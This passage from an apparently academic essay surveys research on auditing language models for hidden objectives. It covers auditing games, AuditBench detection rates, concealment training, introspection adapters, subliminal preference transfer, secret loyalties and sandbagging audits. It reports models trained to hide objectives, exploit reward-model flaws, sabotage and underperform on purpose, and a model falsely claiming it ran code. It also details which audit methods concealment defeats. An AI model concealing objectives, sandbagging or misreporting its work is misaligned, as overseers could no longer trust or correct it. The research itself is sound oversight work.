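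Lindsey also ran a test similar to choice blindness experiments. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's response and then asked whether it had meant to say this. Normally the model said it had been an accident. But if he had also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity from before the word appeared, the model tended to accept the word as its own. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether an agent knows who was responsible, although for an output and not for a preference. It also shows that an outsider can falsify the internal record on which such knowledge depends.

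By contrast, a swapped choice is easy to detect when the original is visible. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes a pilot study in which an experimenter told DeepSeek-V3 that it had preferred the response it had rejected. The model objected in 99 of 100 cases because it could look up its real choice earlier in the conversation. In a case where its initial preference was weak, it accepted the false claim and argued against its own earlier reasons.

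### What this means for preference introspection

We defined preference introspection as an all-or-nothing condition that covers every comparison the agent could make. The models that Plunkett and colleagues tested fall between these extremes, since they knew a good deal about their weights but far from everything. A weaker assumption would limit introspection to strong preferences. Evidence from people gives this some support, because they were more likely to report a swap when they had been confident of their choice.

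Van Eijck's constraint is stronger, because it requires that an agent always know which change took effect in its own preferences. Yoshida and colleagues' results are evidence that language models don't always meet this requirement, at least if greater willingness to help with fraud counts as a change of preference. Even if the models' internal states contained information about the change, the constraint would hold only for the part of the model that has this information, and an auditor who asks questions gets answers from the part that doesn't.

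We argued earlier that asking A about a change is useless if A cannot tell *change* from *nothing*, unless A's answers come directly from its preferences. Vaugrante and colleagues' results suggest that this exception matters in practice, because their models' ratings changed when their behaviour did, whether or not the models knew of any change. An auditor who repeats last month's questions and compares the answers may therefore find a change that the model itself could not report. This would have worked less well for the smaller repaired models, whose ratings improved more than their behaviour.

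This evidence comes from a limited range of models and tasks. Plunkett and colleagues used models from 2024, and the newest Claude model in Lindsey's experiments was Opus 4.1. Only Blandfort and Pawar tested recent frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. These models described themselves no more accurately than smaller ones did, though the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a small improvement. The tasks ranged from choosing flats for Macbeth to noticing the word "poetry", and none exactly matched the case of A and D.

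An experimenter could test that case by taking many copies of a model that prefers a to b, reversing the preference in half of them, and training the other half for just as long without changing it. The experimenter would then ask each copy, in separate conversations, which option it prefers, whether its preference has changed and who changed it. Other models could answer the same questions about the copies, to show how much an outsider could guess. If the reversed copies correctly said that they prefer b but claimed a change no more often than the unreversed copies, they would know their present preference without knowing that it had changed.

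## Evidence on whether auditors can find hidden objectives in language models

Besides asking A about itself, U can watch A's choices and may be able to inspect A's internal activity or the data D used to train it. Researchers test how well these methods work with *auditing games*, in which one team gives a model a hidden objective and another team tries to find it. The first team plays the role of D, the model is A and the second team plays the role of U. Some of the objectives in these games are habits, such as flattering the user, but on the dispositional view they are close enough to preferences for our purposes.

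### A game with four teams

In an early game of this kind, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in *reward models*, which score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so (*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, 2025). One supposed flaw was that reward models gave higher scores to answers that recommend films, so the model recommended films without being asked. Four human teams with differing access to the model then investigated it, and three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that questioning the model directly did not work under realistic conditions, but that tools that inspect its internal activity could recover the objective. With one model and four teams, the game shows that auditors can succeed but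 not how often they would.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a public version of the model and questioned it about its objective at each stage of training. Before they trained it to conceal this objective, the model often disclosed it. When asked why it kept recommending films, for example, it replied that reward models favour such answers. After the concealment training, it almost never disclosed the objective, even when the questioner already knew it.

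So the model could describe its objective at first, but possibly not by introspection. Its training included documents about the flaws, and its explanation cited a study that those documents described. It may have learned about itself from them, much as an outsider would.

Its later silence is harder to interpret, because the training may have taught it to withhold what it knew or may have damaged its ability to describe itself. Some of the information survived, since the researchers found a pattern of internal activity that appears both when the model exploits a flaw and when it reads the documents about such flaws. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) then gave the concealing model one of the small components described in the last section, which help a model report what it has learned. With this adapter the model reported 16 of its 52 tendencies, up from 2 without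 it. But it never said that it was trying to please reward models, the objective behind all 52.

*Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Anthropic, 2025) repeated the original game with AI agents in place of the human teams. A single agent found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent. Single agents tended to fixate on their first idea. Success depended mainly on tools for inspecting the model's internal activity and searching its training data. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agents, so the agents might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

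### Detection rates by type of access

AuditBench replaces the single model with 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as scepticism about laws on AI or giving only positive feedback to people who say they work for Anthropic. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, which succeeded if any guess was right.

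| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5 |
| A tool that steers the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3 |
| Transcripts from Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9 |
| One of three unusual ways of prompting the model | 34.5 to 35.0 |
| Prefilling (writing the start of the model's answer), with a helper | 51.6 |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2 |
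| Having the model continue plain text outside a chat, with a helper | 58.0 |

The helper is a second model that writes many different inputs. Without the helper, the same three methods were no better than ordinary chat, so most of the gain came from trying more inputs.

Access to the model's internals helped less than one might expect from the four-team game. On the easiest group of models, the five tools with such access raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger kind of concealment training, they lowered it by about 4 percentage points. None of the tools searched the training data, although such searches had been important in the four-team game.

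Results also depended on whether a model had learned its behaviour from written descriptions or from demonstrations. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of attempts on models that learned from descriptions and had the weaker concealment training, but in 22.2 per cent on models that learned from demonstrations and had the stronger kind. The models that learned from descriptions also confessed more readily.

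Introspection adapters do slightly better. In Shenoy and colleagues' tests, an agent succeeded in 59 per cent of attempts with an adapter and 53 per cent with the next-best tool. The 53 per cent is below the 58.0 per cent in the table, so part of the adapter's lead may come from differences between the two sets of runs. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) trained adapters on blends of fine-tuned models as well as the originals. This made the audited models name their hidden behaviour 4.7 percentage points more often, which is a different measure from the agent's success rate.

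These figures don't measure how often an auditor would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none, because every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour and the auditing agent knows it. False reports are a real problem for the adapters. When Shenoy and colleagues applied one to the original model, many of the behaviours it reported were false and copied from the adapter's own training. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated auditor identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless models. But nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so they correspond to an agent that takes b openly, which is the easiest case for U.

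*Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that it is also uncertain how far results for planted behaviours apply to behaviours that arise by themselves. In medical models, *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that measures of a test model's realism correlate with the results of auditing it, so audits of unrealistic test models may be misleading.

### Testing a model by training it

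If A and an innocent model give the same answers to every question U asks, U can try changing both models slightly. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) made five pairs of models. One model in each pair had a hidden behaviour, such as ignoring flaws in the user's reasoning, that appeared only when the model was told nobody would review its answers. The other model never behaved this way. Ten ways of prompting the models failed to tell the two in each pair apart.

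The researchers then trained each model on open examples of the behaviour, adjusting only a small share of its parameters. The model that already had the behaviour in some circumstances soon showed it in all circumstances, while its partner learned it more slowly. For most behaviours the difference was greatest when they adjusted 3 to 10 per cent of the parameters. Neither model learned anything when they adjusted too few, and both learned quickly when they adjusted too many.

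The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. An earlier search through many prompts had found that a Qwen model sometimes claims to have run code when it has not, but had found no prompts that make it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues adjusted 5 per cent of the trainable parameters, the false claims reached 64 per cent of the level that unrestricted training produced, while the angry outbursts and drug recommendations did not appear.

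U has to supply the examples for this test, so U must already suspect something. The examples need not match exactly, since ones on a related topic were enough to distinguish seven AuditBench models from the original. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

### A preference acquired from unrelated data

So far D has known what it did to A. In *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, D can change A's preferences without knowing. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the design:

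1. The experimenters instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats, for example, and have it continue sequences of random numbers.
2. They discard any answer that contains anything but properly formatted numbers.
3. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on the numbers, without showing it the instruction.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's favourite animal, although no animals appear in its training data. Cloud and colleagues found this reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but for only four animals in an open Qwen model.

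Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same Qwen model and got the effect for more animals, but only under certain conditions. Before training, the model answered "wolf" 8.9 per cent of the time. After training on numbers from a teacher model that preferred wolves, it answered "wolf" as much as 50.4 per cent of the time when its default *system prompt* (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) was present during both training and questioning. The figure reached 97.9 per cent with a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT at both stages. But when the researchers trained the model with the default prompt and questioned it without a system prompt, it answered "wolf" only 12.9 per cent of the time.

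The effect also depended on *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small addition to the original parameters, which stay unchanged. It was strongest for medium-sized additions and disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters. They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile artefact of LoRA. OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes models for customers, so we cannot tell whether LoRA explains the results for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

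Others disagree about what the dependence on LoRA means. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), a second group also found the effect only with low-rank training but regards that dependence as part of the mechanism. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the effect to a single direction in the model's internal activity. Adding this direction to the original model produces the preference, and removing it from the source of the training data prevents the transfer. Whichever account is right, a developer who uses LoRA can't dismiss the risk as an artefact.

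To avoid such a change, D could take the data from a model unrelated to the student, since the effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes. Ordinary text, as well as numbers, can carry a preference. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), where the data were paraphrases of ordinary sentences, two of five preferences transferred strongly, two weakly and one not at all. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, where each student was trained on data from the previous one, a preference that reached the first student faded only slowly down the chain.

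D also cannot rely on testing for the teacher's own preference. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students of a teacher with a favourite colour often became more likely to name a related colour, so a developer who asks only about emerald may miss the change.

### Searching without knowing the subject

Asking about animals exposes a preference for wolves, but an auditor may have no reason to ask about animals. Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Distill to Detect*, tested auditors in this position. They passed a preference for owls, or for the soft drink Fanta, from a teacher model to a student model through unrelated material. They then chose versions of the student that showed the preference when asked about the subject and almost never otherwise. Petri and the AuditBench agent investigated these models without being told the subject, though Petri was told to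 look for some kind of favouritism.

The researchers also gave the auditors an amplified version of each model. They made it by training a small addition to the original model to imitate the altered one on ordinary prompts. The addition was too small to copy every difference between the two models, so it mainly captured the most consistent one, the preference. The table gives the percentage of 30 sessions in which each auditor found the preference.

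| Preference | Auditor | Altered model | Amplified version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owls | Petri | 37 | 70 |
| Owls | AuditBench agent | 13 | 30 |
| Fanta | Petri | 33 | 100 |
| Fanta | AuditBench agent | 17 | 67 |

Larger additions copied the altered model more faithfully, including its tendency to hide the preference, and helped the auditors much less. The method requires a copy of the model from before the change. As we saw earlier, an agent that did not observe an alteration needs a record of what D did. For the auditor, the old copy partly substitutes for such a record.

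Lamerton and Roger varied how much the auditor knew about models that secretly favoured a particular politician in certain circumstances. Five standard ways of questioning the models never exposed this loyalty when the auditor knew only that a model might have a secret loyalty, or when the auditor also knew the circumstances. When the auditor knew whom the models favoured, the highest success rate for any method and model was 17 per cent.

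### The audits as event models

In each of these studies, U or D first considers several events possible, then makes an observation that may rule some out. The next table also shows whether the audited model knew its objective, as far as the evidence indicates.

| Study | Events the uninformed party could not tell apart | What separated them, if anything did | Did the model know? |
|---|---|---|---|
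| Four-team game | training towards different objectives | internal activity and training data | yes at first, unclear after concealment training |
| AuditBench | training in different behaviours | mostly answers to varied prompts | often at first, unclear after concealment training |
| Overt saboteurs | training to sabotage, harmless training | investigation by a person and an AI agent | unclear |
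| Limited fine-tuning | training in a behaviour, control training | how easily further training brought it out | unclear |
| Subliminal learning | data from a teacher with a preference, data from an ordinary teacher | questions on the right subject, with the right system prompt | it named the animal, but may not have known of a change |
| Amplified preferences | training that instils a preference, other training | comparison with the original model | unclear |
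| Secret loyalty | loyal training, ordinary training | occasionally, questions about the right person | unclear |

In subliminal learning, D is the uninformed party. If D is sure that the numbers are harmless, D's arrows lead only to the event with the ordinary teacher, and D has a false belief about A. Whoever chose the teacher's preference corresponds to the intruder T. AuditBench resembles the case in which U knew that D had changed A but not how, because the auditing agent can rule out the event *nothing* from the start.

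The mapping makes the auditor's task look easier than it is. When A chose between a and b, U knew in advance that a private test would reveal A's preference. Asking about drinks would also be a suitable test for the model that prefers Fanta, but U does not know that this is the test to run. U is like the player in Liu's game who knows that she has a winning reply but not which one it is.

U may not have thought of the true hypothesis. In AuditBench, one model became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this accurately, but the auditing agent misread it as flattery. We can represent the mistake with three events, *nothing*, *flattery* and *enthusiasm*, if U's arrows lead only to the first two. An excited answer is possible only after *flattery* or *enthusiasm*, so when U observes one, U comes to believe that *flattery* occurred, which is consistent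 but false.

Product update cannot represent U thinking of *enthusiasm* for the first time, because an observation never gives U an arrow to an old world that U had already ruled out. Real auditors do form new hypotheses, and some tools help them. In one group of AuditBench models, the agent identified the model that was sceptical about AI laws in 1 of 16 attempts. With a tool that lists recognisable features of a model's internal activity, it saw features related to regulation, asked about them and succeeded in 8. But most detection methods work only if the auditor already knows which behaviour to look for, according to *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026).

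In event models, each observation also determines which events are possible, whereas audit evidence usually only makes some events more likely. Shenoy and colleagues applied an adapter to two models that deliberately underperform on tests. These models described some form of deliberate underperformance in 33.0 per cent of answers, but comparable models that don't underperform deliberately also did so in 15.8 per cent. If half of all models underperformed deliberately, one such answer would raise the probability that a model does so from 50 to about 68 per cent. That would not have been enough in the game described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), where auditors had to assign a probability of at least 90 per cent to every model that was deliberately underperforming and at most 50 per cent to every model that wasn't.

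An auditor has limited time and may not use it well. The AuditBench agent never tried plain-text continuation in two thirds of the attempts in which it could have. More searching helps, but it also produces more false alarms. If Petri detects the preference for owls in 37 per cent of independent sessions, the chance that at least one of five sessions finds it is about 90 per cent. But if each session also had a 10 per cent chance of flagging a model with no hidden preference, five sessions would produce at least one false alarm about 41 per cent of the time. Talaei and colleagues therefore report the share of successful sessions instead of counting a single success as detection.
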